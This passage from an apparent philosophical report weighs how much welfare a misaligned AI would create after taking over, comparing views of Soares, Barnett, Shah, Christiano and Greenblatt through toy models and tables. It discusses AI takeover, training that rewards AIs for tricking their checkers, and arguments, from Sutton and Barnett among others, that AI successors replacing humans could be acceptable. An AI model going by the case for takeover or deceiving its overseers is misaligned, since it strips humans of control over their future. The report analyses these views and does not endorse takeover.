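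But when they force themselves to give a number, they say only that there is "significantly less than a 50 percent chance" that a superintelligence would care about consciousness, and a lower chance that it would care about happy experiences. They add that neither outcome would shock them, because consciousness and pleasure, unlike humour, for example, might be fairly simple solutions to problems that many minds face.

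The 2025 wording allows for much more welfare than the table does. If someone took it to mean a 5% chance that the AI wants happy experiences, and thought such an AI would devote most of its resources to them at a high density, expected V would be nearly 0.05R. The 5% is only an illustration, but the wording doesn't require a chance as low as one in a thousand.

### Whether the view is prejudiced in favour of humans

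Some people think that anyone who expects an AI-run future to be worthless just prefers humans. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone, and called it arrogant to think that our form of life should last for ever. They also cite a report that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of favouring humans over the digital life of the future.

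In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Soares says he would count a future full of strange artificial minds, enjoying themselves in ways he could barely understand, as a win. He calls this broad concern for other minds "cosmopolitan", and he objects to a misaligned AI because it probably wouldn't share that concern. He illustrates this with a story in which humans meet the drones of an alien Ant Queen. The drones would like to kill the humans and lay eggs in their corpses, but the humans are too strong, so they offer to trade instead. When the humans ask whether all sentient beings naturally respect one another, the drones say no and tell them that this is a human trait.

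In another story, an engineer who values complexity finds it reassuring that an AI's goals would be complicated. The AI escapes and fills galaxies with puppet shows, in which human-shaped figures perform dances that satisfy drives left over from its training. No two puppets ever say the same thing, but they feel nothing and nobody is watching.

These stories are a good reply to the charge of prejudice, because a person can value a contented machine as much as a contented human and still dread an AI that would create neither. Yudkowsky and Soares add that tolerance doesn't require handing the universe to something that would stop any other kind of mind from existing.

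The stories don't show that an AI would resemble the Ant Queen, and Soares says he isn't arguing for that there. Someone could agree with everything he says about cosmopolitan values and still think that AIs trained on human writing are likely to acquire some of them.

### From different goals to no welfare

Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether a future would be good by the full range of human values. If only total welfare counts, two of Yudkowsky's three examples look much better. The mind that replays one perfect experience forever would have an allocation share close to one, and its welfare density could also be close to one if the experience is blissful enough. If hedonism is true, the same applies to the mind that enjoys imaginary friendships, and both futures could be nearly the best possible. Only the mind that doesn't care about experience would leave a universe without welfare.

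*Losing the Future* describes a similar case, in which an AI fills the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure. Yudkowsky and Soares call this an incomprehensible tragedy compared with what could have been. A hedonist could agree with all their predictions about such an AI and still think the takeover had gone superbly for the future, however bad it was for the people it killed. Carlsmith says that several of his friends hold views on which endless bliss is a fine outcome, though he admits that his social circles are unusual.

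For a hedonist, then, the case for a tiny share has to rest on how much an AI would have to get right to produce happy minds, rather than to satisfy human values as a whole. *Complexity of value* separates the claim that AIs don't automatically do the right thing from the claim that the right thing is complicated. Someone could accept the first claim and still think that pleasure is simple enough for an AI to end up valuing it by accident. Soares, however, suspects that consciousness depends on intricate machinery. If he is right, an AI whose goal was slightly off might produce things that, like the puppets, have some of the outward signs of pleasure but no feeling.

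Yudkowsky and Soares also expect only a small share of resources to go to minds with welfare that arise as a by-product. They argue that even if the most efficient form of some deep kind of thinking is conscious, an AI that wants tiny titanium cubes probably wouldn't need to spend most of its matter and energy on that kind of thinking.

If Soares is right that misaligned AIs would have nothing in common with us, they would also have little reason to create misery. That is why he puts even Weak Dystopia near zero for them, while the mixture implies about 5% for aliens. He expects the best and the worst futures to come from minds that share some of our concerns, because those minds are more likely to care about experience and could make it good or bad. Evidence that AIs absorb human concerns from training should therefore raise the estimated chances of vast happiness and of vast suffering.

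## The view that the share could match what humans would give

Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, doubts Soares's view that a future under human control would be far more valuable than one under a misaligned AI. He argues that AIs that don't share human preferences might do a good deal for total welfare, and that humans might do less than people assume. He concludes that, for a total utilitarian, the value of alignment work (research on making AIs want what people want) is unclear and perhaps about neutral. He still supports the work because it would clearly benefit people alive now.

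Barnett compares AIs with humans but doesn't estimate the share, so someone can agree with him without expecting the share to be large. If humans and an AI would each devote a thousandth of the reachable universe to good lives, he would be right, but both futures would fall far short of what was possible.

### Why AIs might do as well as humans

Barnett starts from the fact that, under total utilitarianism, it doesn't matter whose preferences are satisfied. On a desire theory of welfare, an AI that wants paperclips and gets them is as well off as a person who wants a garden and gets one. Making the AI want gardens instead would not by itself add any welfare.

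This shows that a difference from human preferences isn't a loss in itself, but the amount of welfare in the two futures could still differ, because what an AI wants also affects how many minds exist. If one AI covers a galaxy with telescopes, for example, the galaxy contains only one mind, however satisfied that mind may be.

On an experience theory, the AIs also have to feel something, and Barnett thinks they probably would. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in both lines, it can't be a very rare accident. He adds that most theories of consciousness describe it by how a system processes information, and a computer could process information in the same way. On global workspace theory, for example, a piece of information becomes conscious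 when the brain makes it available to many of its specialised parts at once.

He then considers the case where such an AI has a goal that seems pointless to us. He quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had warned that an unaligned AI might resemble an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. Barnett replies that the automated PepsiCo could be conscious. He imagines a civilization of AIs that enjoy making paperclips, and he sees no great moral difference between their desire for a paperclip and a person's desire for a luxury watch. Pursuing what feels good to them would produce welfare even if they didn't care about anyone else's happiness.

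A misaligned AI could be conscious and happy making paperclips, but how much welfare it would produce depends on whether it wants the satisfaction or the paperclips. An AI that wants as much satisfaction as possible has a reason to build more minds like its own, or bigger ones, so its allocation share might be near one. The share might be near zero if the AI instead wants as many paperclips as possible, because it would then have a reason to turn almost everything into paperclips, including most of the minds that enjoy them.

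Barnett doesn't expect real AIs to want anything as odd as paperclips, though. Developers train them largely on human writing, which is full of ideas about what is worth having, so he expects an unaligned AI's preferences to resemble the ones in that writing without matching them exactly. He concedes that an AI could learn human concepts without acquiring human preferences.

### Why humans might not do very well

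The other half of Barnett's case is that humans would devote only a small share to such minds, which makes it easier for an AI to match. Few people are total utilitarians, and apart from wanting children, most people express no strong wish to add conscious beings to the universe. He thinks people most often create such beings to use them, as when farmers raise animals for meat. He also expects people in an aligned future to spend mainly on their own comfort and their families'.

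Some common preferences even work against total welfare. Most people want to keep wild places natural, while a utilitarian might want to relieve the suffering of wild animals there or build data centres full of happy minds. Barnett knows of no country that has tried the drastic measures to raise birth rates that strict total utilitarianism might recommend. An AI without these attitudes could produce more welfare than one that respected them.

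The point about preserving nature matters only if people would extend it to other stars. Keeping the whole Earth as a park would lose almost no value by a total utilitarian's standards. But if people insisted on leaving nine in ten galaxies untouched, the human benchmark could fall by about 90%.

Barnett also suggests that a large population of AIs might have more total welfare than a small population of rich humans. Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources, and a being that consumes c units has a welfare of 1 + ln c, so each extra unit adds less than the last. Ten humans with 100 units each would have a total welfare of about 56. A thousand AIs with one unit each would have 1,000. The example assumes that an AI gets as much welfare from a unit as a human does, and that the humans don't use any of their wealth to create more minds, though they could if they were able to build digital people.

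He expects many conscious minds to exist because they are useful for producing goods. The most efficient designs should be much the same whether the customers are humans or AIs. If so, the share of resources that goes to minds as a by-product of production gives no reason to prefer a human future or an AI one. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who commented on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, thinks this matters little because nearly all the value will come from deliberate efforts to produce it.

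The low bar is a good reason not to assume that humans would fill the universe with happy minds. It is much weaker evidence that AIs would do as well as humans, because AIs could easily fall below even a low bar.

### A thousand to one

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, makes the most precise objection in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum comments. He finds it "pretty wild" to think that unaligned AIs, whose values nobody knows, would serve total utilitarianism better than humans, some of whom are known to be total utilitarians. He illustrates the objection with a toy model in which AIs share our broad moral concepts, as Barnett claims they will.

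Suppose that a million value systems fit those concepts, including "Rohin's values", and that human values are a random sample of them, with each system in the sample given equal weight. Shah's result implies a sample of 1,000. Shah knows that his own values are in the sample because he is human, so an AI aligned with humanity would give them a weight of 1/1,000.

An unaligned AI's values are a fresh sample from the same million. If that sample contains S systems, the chance that Rohin's values are among them is S/1,000,000. If they are, they get a weight of 1/S. Their expected weight is

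S/1,000,000 × 1/S = 1/1,000,000

S cancels, so the answer is the same whether the AI has one value or thousands. Shah's values do a thousand times better under the aligned AI, and he says readers can replace "Rohin's values" with "utilitarianism". If an AI gives each value system resources in proportion to its weight, each weight is the share the AI deliberately gives that system.

The arithmetic is right, but the factor of 1,000 comes from assuming that only one of the million systems would lead an AI to create happy minds. If more of them would, the human advantage shrinks quickly. In the table, the rest of the model stays the same, and we assume we know only that at least one such system is in the human sample.

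| Systems in the million that favour happy minds | Expected weight under an unaligned AI | Expected weight under an aligned AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.01% | about 0.105% | about 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 0.16% | about 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 1% | about 1% | about 1 |

In the top row, it is very lucky that any human has the right values, and a new sample would almost certainly contain no system that has them. In the bottom row, almost any sample of 1,000 would contain about ten systems that favour happy minds, so the human sample is typical.

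The model therefore shows that resampling is terrible for rare values, but it doesn't show that concern for happy minds is rare. Shah says he meant only to show why resampling one's values looks bad when all else is equal, and that the model doesn't capture his own view of how easily humans might have failed to become utilitarians.

### Whether the same reasoning counts against having children

Barnett asked Shah whether he would feel the same about the next generation of humans, whose values are also unknown. Barnett points out that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 or 1,000 years ago, so it might be gone in another 500. He argues that if resampling values is so dangerous, the replacement of parents by children should worry Shah almost as much as unaligned AI does. He adds that it doesn't help much that the children will be human unless moral values are mostly inborn, and he thinks there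 is little evidence that they are.

Shah accepts part of this. He would think it a bad outcome if future people believed that the only glory was in war and had the power to impose that belief on the reachable universe. But he expects his values to be closer to theirs than to an unaligned AI's, because he shares far more background with them. That could hold even if values aren't inborn, since some may suit almost any human culture, and so recur, without suiting a culture of AIs.

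Barnett considers three other changes that would put less familiar minds in charge: genetically engineering humans, copying humans onto computers, and letting in a conscious alien species of about human ability through a portal. Each could change present human values a great deal, and he doesn't think it's obvious that any would be worse for total welfare. Shah isn't troubled by the first two, since he expects those beings to keep values like ours. He finds the aliens more worrying than an AI of human ability, because people would have less control over them, but less worrying than unaligned AI in general, which could become superintelligent.

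Shah needs another premise to answer Barnett's question. The toy model treats every fresh sample of values alike, so by itself it can't explain why a new AI is worse than a new generation. Shah says children's values aren't a fresh sample, which seems right, since children grow up with human bodies and human parents. But AIs learn from human writing, so their values may not be an entirely fresh sample either. The remaining disagreement is about how much of human values AIs learn from that writing.

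Another commenter argued that total utilitarians should prefer human control even if AIs might do equally well, because humans could hand over the universe later if that turned out to be a good idea, whereas a takeover would remove that choice. Barnett objects that this favours human judgement for no good reason, and that waiting isn't neutral, since people alive now would die and their successors would make the decision. But neither those deaths nor the delay would matter much to someone who counts only total welfare. The better reply is that keeping the choice open is valuable only if humans would use it well, which Barnett doubts.

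### Where concern for happiness comes from

Barnett also answers the toy model by arguing that concern for happiness may be common among minds of all sorts. Humans aren't obsessed with building pyramids, he says, so there is no reason to think our interest in pyramids is unusually high, and aliens or AIs might easily have as much or more. In the same way, humans are only slightly utilitarian, so it wouldn't be surprising if AIs were just as utilitarian. Creating lots of good experiences is also a simple aim that many kinds of conscious mind might come up with.

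This argument is strong if humans and AIs draw their values from the same pool, because human values are then a sample of what the pool contains. If ten of every 1,000 human value systems favour happy minds, the best guess is that an AI has about a 1% chance of favouring them too. The low level of human utilitarianism would still reduce the expected allocation share, but by the same amount for humans and AIs.

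Shah denies that the pool is the same. He thinks simplicity is only a small part of why some humans are utilitarians. Humans also feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, so they know from experience that suffering is bad and can be moved by the suffering of others. If AIs lack those features, the human figure is weak evidence about them. He adds that welfare differs from pyramids in the relevant way, because some humans want to maximize welfare and he knows of none who want to maximize pyramids.

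Barnett thinks AIs will probably feel pleasure and pain, for the reasons he gave about octopuses. Shah replies that octopuses show only that consciousness tends to arise in intelligent animals that evolved. A brain has to learn and act at the same time, and pleasure and pain may be how it does both. AI developers separate learning from acting. In the usual training method, an algorithm scores the AI's output and then adjusts its internal connections, but the score is never an input to the AI's own thinking, so it is hard to see how the AI could experience it. Shah gives about a 20% chance that some explanation of this kind is right, and calls the number very made-up. He agrees that AIs might have feelings, so his argument doesn't depend on their having none.

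Empathy matters more to Barnett's argument. He expects AIs to have cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what others are feeling, because it is useful, but they might lack affective empathy, which means sharing the feeling. He doubts this would matter much. He has the impression, which he admits is anecdotal, that utilitarians are more common among autistic people, whom he takes to have less affective empathy than others. Shah isn't persuaded. Almost all humans have some affective empathy, so comparing them can't show what happens in a mind with none.

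Shah's argument seems stronger than Barnett's. A con artist can have excellent cognitive empathy without caring about others, and Barnett's anecdote would be weak evidence even about humans. But Shah explains only how a person comes to care about happiness without being taught to. An AI might learn the same concern from what caring people wrote, even if it could never develop it from its own experience. Neither Shah nor Barnett offers evidence on whether that happens.

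Shah also argues that Barnett's arguments can be reversed. Barnett says AIs may lack the human intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism, but they may equally lack the ones that support it, and an AI with neither wouldn't create happy minds. Barnett also says AIs may care more than humans about reproducing, but they may care less, given that a large majority of humans have at least one child. Barnett thinks the two sides of these comparisons aren't symmetrical, but he doesn't explain why in his reply. As they stand, the comparisons support uncertainty about AIs but not an expectation of parity.

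### Which AIs the argument is about

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an unaligned AI. In his replies to Shah, Barnett says he means the AIs that companies would build by default if alignment researchers quit. Engineers would still train those AIs to be helpful and to get along with people, because otherwise nobody would buy them. He compares them with employees, who don't share all their employer's preferences but are still mostly docile and fit into the surrounding culture. In 2024 he guessed that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was already more utilitarian than the average human in a meaningful sense.

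Shah answers that this sounds like an AI whose makers were fairly successful at aligning it, and that he might well agree with Barnett about such AIs. A guess about GPT-4 is also more informative about what a trained assistant says than about what it would do if it controlled a galaxy.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects unaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade their labour for property, rather than a single AI to overthrow the world's governments. That would not be a takeover as defined here, because the definition excludes honest trade. His argument for parity is mostly about these peaceful AIs, and AIs that take over by force or fraud may differ from them in ways that affect the share.

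Barnett has said that he doesn't regard a takeover as strong evidence that an AI's values are bad. He points out that humans also mislead each other about their motives, and that many people would probably act quite differently as world dictator from how they say they would. This is a fair reason to be suspicious of humans, but the human benchmark doesn't assume that a human dictator rules the universe. If one did, the comparison with a treacherous AI might well be closer.

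### Other defenders of AI successors

Some writers go further than Barnett and welcome the replacement of humans by machines. Richard Sutton, for example, called it arrogant to think that our form of life should last for ever. His claim is about whether humans are entitled to stay in charge, and it is compatible with machines devoting any share of the reachable universe to minds with welfare, including none.

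Derek Shiller's 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* is closer to the total view. He argues that if we could create artificial beings with any physical and mental traits we liked, and they could live much better lives than ours, we would have strong moral reason to let them have the planet's resources in our place. He doesn't estimate what share of the universe a misaligned AI would give to such beings. His argument depends on people choosing the successors' traits, which the makers of a misaligned AI failed to do. If anything, he describes one way humans could raise the human benchmark.

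### Barnett's own estimates

In his exchange with Shah, Barnett puts the chance that alignment work is harmful on utilitarian grounds at more than 30%, and perhaps more than 40%. Shah agrees that such an outcome is plausible. But the expected value also depends on how much welfare AIs would produce compared with humans. Suppose AIs have a 35% chance of doing better than humans and would otherwise produce no welfare. If doing better means producing 1.5 times as much welfare, their expected total is only about half the human one, but at ten times as much it is 3.5 times the human one. Barnett gives some reasons to think a large multiple is possible, such as that AIs might get more welfare out of each unit of matter, but he doesn't say how much more.

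He came closer to a direct comparison in an earlier online discussion, where he rated four futures against an aligned AI built the next day:

| Future | Value to Barnett |
|---|---|
| Aligned AI built tomorrow | 100% |
| Aligned AI built in 100 years | 50% |
| Unaligned AI built in 100 years | 25% |
| Unaligned AI built tomorrow | 15% |

These figures are much less favorable to AIs than his essay, but they reflect everything he values, not just total welfare. Waiting a century would lose almost none of the reachable universe, so a strict total utilitarian would rate the first two futures almost equally if the aligned AI were certain to arrive in both. Barnett halves the value because he also cares about the people alive now, their relationships and communities, and today's values, much of which he expects to be gone in 100 years. He doesn't explain why he rates unaligned AI higher after the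 same delay, but presumably it's because people alive today would have lived out their lives before it arrived.

The more useful comparison is between the two AIs built in 100 years, since nearly everyone alive today would be dead in both cases. Barnett values the unaligned one half as much as the aligned one. That ratio may include things other than welfare, and he said he hadn't thought much about the exact numbers. If it roughly tracks welfare, he expects a misaligned AI to fall short of humans by a factor of about two, a much smaller gap than Soares describes.

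## The view that some value survives, but much less

Barnett's rough ratings imply that a misaligned AI would produce about half as much value as humans would. Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt expect less than that, but still much more than nothing. Christiano set out his view in a 2018 essay, published while he was a researcher at OpenAI, and in the comments under it. Greenblatt, now chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has explained his view mostly in online replies, and he says he agrees with almost all of Christiano's essay.

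They agree that nearly all welfare in the far future will come from agents trying to create it. If so, what an AI wants matters far more than whether it feels anything.

Christiano guessed that an unaligned AI pursuing its own goals would recover 25% of the expected value that people lose by failing to build an aligned one. He gave the number only "if you forced me", and said more thinking could change it to 0% or to more than 90%. The 25% may also be too high for an AI that seizes power, because part of his essay is about a fallback plan in which people carefully choose an unaligned AI and hand over control.

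### Wanting good things and being able to suffer

Christiano separates the question of whether an AI can suffer, in which case people could wrong it, from the question of whether it has preferences that are morally good to satisfy. He thinks the link between the two is complicated, and that the second is mostly what matters over the long run.

Greenblatt has an example that makes the difference clear. He compares three societies that might inherit the universe:

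- humans very similar to us
- humans who are just like us except that their genes make them want as many paperclips as possible, and no amount of reflection would change their minds
- aliens who differ from us in almost every way but have something like our concepts of pain, pleasure and altruism, and care about them about as much as we do

He would be almost equally happy with the first and the third, and quite unhappy with the second. The paperclip-loving humans are as conscious as anyone alive today. But they care about everything else only as a means to paperclips, so they would have no reason to fill a galaxy with people instead of paperclips.

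Christiano worries that compassionate people will confuse the two properties. Someone who argues that we should treat a conscious AI well can easily end up arguing that we should be happy with whatever it does. Developers will also be able to make AIs that are very good at attracting sympathy, even if their goals are worthless. Anyone who objected to those goals might look like a monster. He accepts that people could also make the opposite mistake and be cruel to AIs that deserve sympathy.

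### The automated corporation

Many people feel that we should wish our AI descendants well, as we would our children. Christiano thinks comparing AIs to the companies we create would be just as accurate. AIs that resemble children would spread through the universe making some strange equivalent of art, while AIs that resemble companies would be like the automated PepsiCo that Barnett quoted, which might go on maximizing some strange equivalent of profit long after profit has stopped being useful.

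Christiano gives a reason to take the company seriously in 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, an interview from his time at OpenAI. It may be easy to train AIs to make profits, attract visitors to a website or get users to press a button saying that the AI did well, but much harder to train them to want what people want. Competing companies and countries will be tempted to use whichever AI is most effective, so the world could end up controlled by systems that are very good at pursuing the goals that are easy to train.

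Christiano doesn't deny Barnett's reply that such a company could be conscious. He says PepsiCo's profits might even be valuable in themselves, though this certainly isn't obvious. But a company that wants profit has no reason to produce extra enjoyment, and neither does an AI that wants paperclips rather than satisfaction.

The comparison shows that usefulness to a developer doesn't guarantee a good future, but it doesn't show that AIs will resemble companies. Christiano says that neither the child analogy nor the company analogy is "remotely accurate".

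He also argues that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, meaning that he would rather put one of them in charge than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor has to be worth at least 90% as much as an aligned AI. A few unaligned AIs could be worth that much even if the average is 25%, as long as most of the others are close to worthless.

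Christiano's example of one that might pass is deliberately far-fetched. Programmers simulate the Earth, wait for evolution to produce a civilization slightly less advanced than ours, then show its people the real world and give them control. Nobody has aligned these people with human wishes, but they come from much the same process as we do, and he doubts that the value of what they did would depend on details such as whether their planets were 10% smaller. He thinks real AIs would almost certainly come from a different process, and that this makes it much harder to say how good they would be.

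### Why accidental welfare would be scarce

In a comment on his essay, Christiano considers an AI whose goal is to create some kind of object that happens to be conscious and have valuable experiences. He expects the total value of these experiences would still be too small to matter morally, because nobody is optimizing for it.

Suppose an AI's goal is to build as many telescopes as possible, and each telescope has a small controller that mildly enjoys pointing it. The AI will build each controller with as few resources as it can and won't use any more to make it happier. Let R be the value of devoting all resources to the best possible lives. If the controllers take up 0.1% of the resources and have 0.1% of the welfare density of those lives, they add a millionth of R. A second AI with the same goal that sets aside 1% of its resources for the best possible lives adds 0.01R, which is 10,000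 times as much.

Greenblatt makes a similar argument about production in general. He expects only a tiny fraction of all computing to go towards producing goods, only some of that to involve anything that matters morally, and the part that matters to be far less valuable than the same computing would be if used for good lives. He also expects side effects to matter less as technology improves. For example, the cheapest possible way to make meat would very likely involve no animals that suffer.

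The claim depends heavily on those steps. If half the resources went to conscious workers whose lives had a density of 0.1, the workers would add 0.05R without anyone trying to make them happy, a large part of the total Greenblatt expects from an AI. So someone who thinks that ordinary contented lives are nearly as good as lives can be, and that most useful work requires them, should reject the claim.

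### An AI that wants pleasure for itself

In his exchange with Greenblatt, Barnett returned to his point that an AI could produce welfare by pursuing its own pleasure. He argued that an extremely intense good experience should count equally whether the AI gives it to itself or to someone else.

Greenblatt argues that selfish agents would create far fewer minds unless they also wanted more minds to exist, so they would be a very inefficient source of welfare. If a trillion AIs each wanted a pleasant life and needed one star to have it, together they would use between a billionth and a hundred-billionth of the reachable stars, and that desire would give them no reason to use the rest.

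This answer works for AIs that can have enough pleasure, but not for an AI that always wants more. As the last section noted, such an AI has a reason to build bigger minds or more of them. Signals between galaxies would take millions of years or longer, so it couldn't run a single mind across many of them in any ordinary sense, but it could run a copy of itself in each one and count the copies' pleasure as its own. Greenblatt allows for something like this when he says that how much welfare selfish AIs would produce depends on exactly what "selfish" means.

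His central claim is consistent with the example, because the AI is trying to produce pleasant states, so the resources it spends on its own welfare belong to the deliberate share. But the example contradicts the idea that the AI's own experience hardly matters. Suppose two AIs both want to keep some internal signal as high as possible, but a high signal feels wonderful to the first and like nothing to the second. Even if they built identical machines in every galaxy, the first could produce a large part of R while the second produced none of it. As far as anyone could tell from their behaviour, their preferences would be the same.

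How much this exception matters depends on how common such AIs are. Greenblatt thinks they are unlikely, because he expects current training methods to produce AIs that want certain outcomes in the world and don't care about their own experiences. He offers this as a guess, and a better understanding of training could overturn it.

### What Greenblatt's numbers mean

In the online discussion where Barnett rated his four futures, Greenblatt estimated that AIs that take over would achieve 10–30% of the value of human control, and that aliens who inherited the universe would achieve 50–90%. He had spent "maybe 1 person day" on the question, and he thought the people whose judgement he would trust had spent less than three working years on it in total, which he found strikingly little for something so important.

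These figures are fractions of value as Greenblatt judges it, so they don't mean that an AI would devote 10–30% of the galaxies to happy minds. Greenblatt says that he doesn't care about a simplified version of total utilitarianism and that what counts for him is what he would endorse after reflection. But he expects his reflective views to be roughly utilitarian, so it's reasonable to translate his numbers into rough estimates of welfare.

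Suppose humans would achieve half of the best possible total, or 0.5R, which is roughly in line with his forecast. An AI that achieved 20% of that would produce 0.1R. Very different futures can have this expected value under the formula given earlier in the report.

| What the AI does | Share spent on good lives | Welfare density | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always spends a tenth on the best lives | 10% | 1 | 0.1R |
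| Always spends everything on much poorer lives | 100% | 0.1 | 0.1R |
| Has a 10% chance of spending everything on the best lives, and otherwise spends nothing | 100% or 0% | 1 | 0.1R |

If humans would achieve only 0.01R, the same 20% would be 0.002R, which an AI could produce by spending 0.2% of its resources on the best lives. We can therefore infer little from Greenblatt's percentages about the share of resources an AI would devote to minds with welfare without knowing how much value humans would achieve.

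With the benchmark at 0.5R, though, even the bottom of his range, 10%, implies an expected V of 0.05R. Since no outcome can be better than R, an average that high requires at least a 4% chance that the AI produces more than a hundredth of R. If fairly happy human lives have a density of 1%, a hundredth of R is where Soares's "Pretty Good" class begins, and Soares gives that class and the two above it less than 0.5% each. Both researchers would call a takeover a catastrophe, but they disagree quite sharply about how likely a good future is after one.

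The chance has to come mainly from AIs whose idea of a good life is close to Greenblatt's. He thinks that even if two agents both want to create as many good experiences as possible, one could easily use the same computing to produce 100 times less of what the other values. An AI with a density of 0.01 would produce only 0.01R even if it filled the whole reachable universe, a fifth of the bottom of his range.

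Greenblatt later gave another pair of numbers in answer to questions that Eric Neyman had posted online. He wrote that human control would lose about a third of the value that he could achieve if he were in control himself, and that for AI values "it's more like 1/9 of the value". The ninth must be the share that an AI would keep, not the share it would lose, because he had just said he would like AI values less than human ones. Humans would keep two thirds, so AI control would achieve a sixth as much value as human control, or about 17%, which is within his earlier range. If he meant that humans would keep a third, the figure would be about 33%, slightly above that range. He called these numbers "incredibly unconfident".

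The ninth leaves out trade with distant civilizations, which he guesses might account for half the value of a future under misaligned AI. He doesn't say whether the earlier 10–30% included trade. If it did, the AI's own goals might contribute only 5–15% of the value of human control.

Suffering could also lower the total. Greenblatt guesses that the worst use of a unit of computing might be about five times as bad as the best use is good. If so, an AI that spent 1% of its resources on the worst lives would subtract 0.05R, half of the total in the table. He sees no strong reason to expect an AI to do this, and he thinks accidental suffering would be far milder. Another participant in the thread disagreed and expected the value of a misaligned AI's universe to be negative, partly because they gave suffering extra weight.

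Greenblatt thinks a takeover would have positive total value but would probably be somewhat worse than if no civilization from Earth ever spread into space, because aliens might otherwise use some of the same galaxies. At the midpoints of his ranges, AI control is worth 20% as much as human control, and alien control is worth 70% as much. The AI would then do more harm than good if aliens would otherwise have used more than about 29% of the resources it took. If nobody else would ever have used them, he thinks the AI's control would be considerably better than nothing.

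### What a successful takeover says about the AI

Barnett found it bizarre to rate aliens above AIs. Developers train AIs on human writing and try to give them acceptable goals, while nobody does either for aliens.

Greenblatt gives two reasons for his ranking. He feels he should be willing to swap places with aliens, because they would be in much the same position as us, but he feels this less about AIs. He also asks Barnett to imagine a future AI that might spend the equivalent of 100 million years learning to predict the next word of low-quality web text and machine-written text. (He put the largest training runs of the time at about three million years by the same measure.) Its developers then select it aggressively for results, which rewards it for tricking the people who check its work. He says this scenario is somewhat worse than he expects in a typical case.

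His argument also relies on considering only AIs that have taken over. The developers presumably tried to make an AI that wouldn't seize power, and they failed. That is evidence that they also failed to give it the other values they wanted.

Barnett denies that an AI takeover would be strong evidence of bad values. He said that "takeover" was too vague to be informative, and asked whether Europe had taken over the world in the age of imperialism. Greenblatt replied that he meant something like a coup or revolution by AIs, which might be bloodless, and that he thought it about 25% likely. His later *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a stricter definition, which excludes power that AIs gain through deals they largely honour. At other times he has used the word to include misaligned AIs that become rich legally. Getting rich that way would be much weaker evidence of bad values, since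 an AI can do it without betraying anyone.

Barnett's main reply, that humans also mislead each other, is a good point about the comparison with aliens, because it applies to them too. Greenblatt imagines giving the universe to aliens, whereas his AIs have taken it, and that difference may explain some of the gap between 50–90% for aliens and 10–30% for AIs. Aliens who had conquered the Earth might also deserve a lower score. But the reply doesn't show that a takeover is uninformative, just as learning that a politician came to power in a coup is informative even though most politicians mislead people to some extent.

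How informative a takeover is about an AI's values depends on which AIs are more likely to attempt one and succeed. Suppose that half of all AIs capable of a takeover care about creating happy minds and half are indifferent. The table shows what proportion of the successful AIs would care, using invented probabilities that each kind attempts a takeover and succeeds.

| Chance that a caring AI takes over | Chance that an indifferent AI takes over | Proportion of successful AIs that care |
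|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 1% | 20% | about 5% |
| 20% | 5% | 80% |

Greenblatt's argument implies the second or third row. If the same training instils both concern for others and respect for human control, an AI that lacks the second probably lacks the first. But the last row is also possible. An AI that wants billions of galaxies full of happy minds has far more to gain from power than one that only wants a good score on its next test, especially if it thinks humans would waste the galaxies. So a takeover is evidence of ambition as well as of failed training, and the ambition could be for something good.

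Greenblatt didn't strongly dispute what Barnett said about deception. He said he was more concerned that training would select for AIs that are "generally ruthlessly pursuing reward". Barnett doubted the strong version of this and pointed out that humans are ruthless about survival and status. Even a ruthless AI could fill galaxies with happy minds if that was its goal. Greenblatt's low estimate therefore depends on his expectation that training will leave AIs with messy, specific goals that have little to do with anyone's welfare.

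## Minds that exist only to do the work

Christiano and Greenblatt expect little welfare from minds that an AI runs only because they are useful. Whether they are right depends on three quantities:

Expected by-product welfare = R × w × p × d

Here w is the fraction of reachable resources that the AI spends on thinking and labour, p is the chance that this work involves experience, and d is the welfare density of the workers if it does. The value of d is negative if the workers' lives are bad on balance. Multiplying w by p gives the expected by-product share. R is still the welfare that the resources would produce at their best use. The formula simplifies by treating w, p and d as independent, since a goal that requires endless hard thinking probably raises both w and p.

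### How much work there would be

By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, launching the probes takes very little energy, and even a few thousand years of construction in every galaxy would be brief compared with a future that could last trillions of years. So w depends mainly on how much work is left once the AI has built what it wants.

An AI that wants to turn as much iron as possible into perfect spheres can't use the same iron for computers, so once it has made the spheres, it has a reason to keep only a few machines to guard them. An AI that wants new theorems will never run out of them to prove, so it could run artificial mathematicians on nearly everything it owns for as long as it has energy. The table uses invented numbers to compare these two AIs with one that wants more digits of pi.

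| Goal | w | p | d | Expected by-product welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron spheres | 0.000001 | 20% | 0.01 | 0.000000002R |
| Digits of pi | 0.9 | 0.0001% | 0.01 | 0.000000009R |
| New theorems | 0.9 | 20% | 0.01 | 0.0018R |

The AI that wants theorems produces 900,000 times as much welfare as the one that wants spheres, although neither cares about anyone. To produce that much welfare deliberately, an AI would have to devote 0.18% of its resources to the best possible lives. Endless computing adds welfare only if the work is difficult in a way that might require a mind. Calculating pi never ends either, but a short fixed program can do it, and few people would expect that program to feel anything.

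An AI that wanted only a million spheres might do more work than one that wanted as many as possible. Once it had made them, it could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, and it would have no other use for the rest of the universe, so it might use whole galaxies to check.

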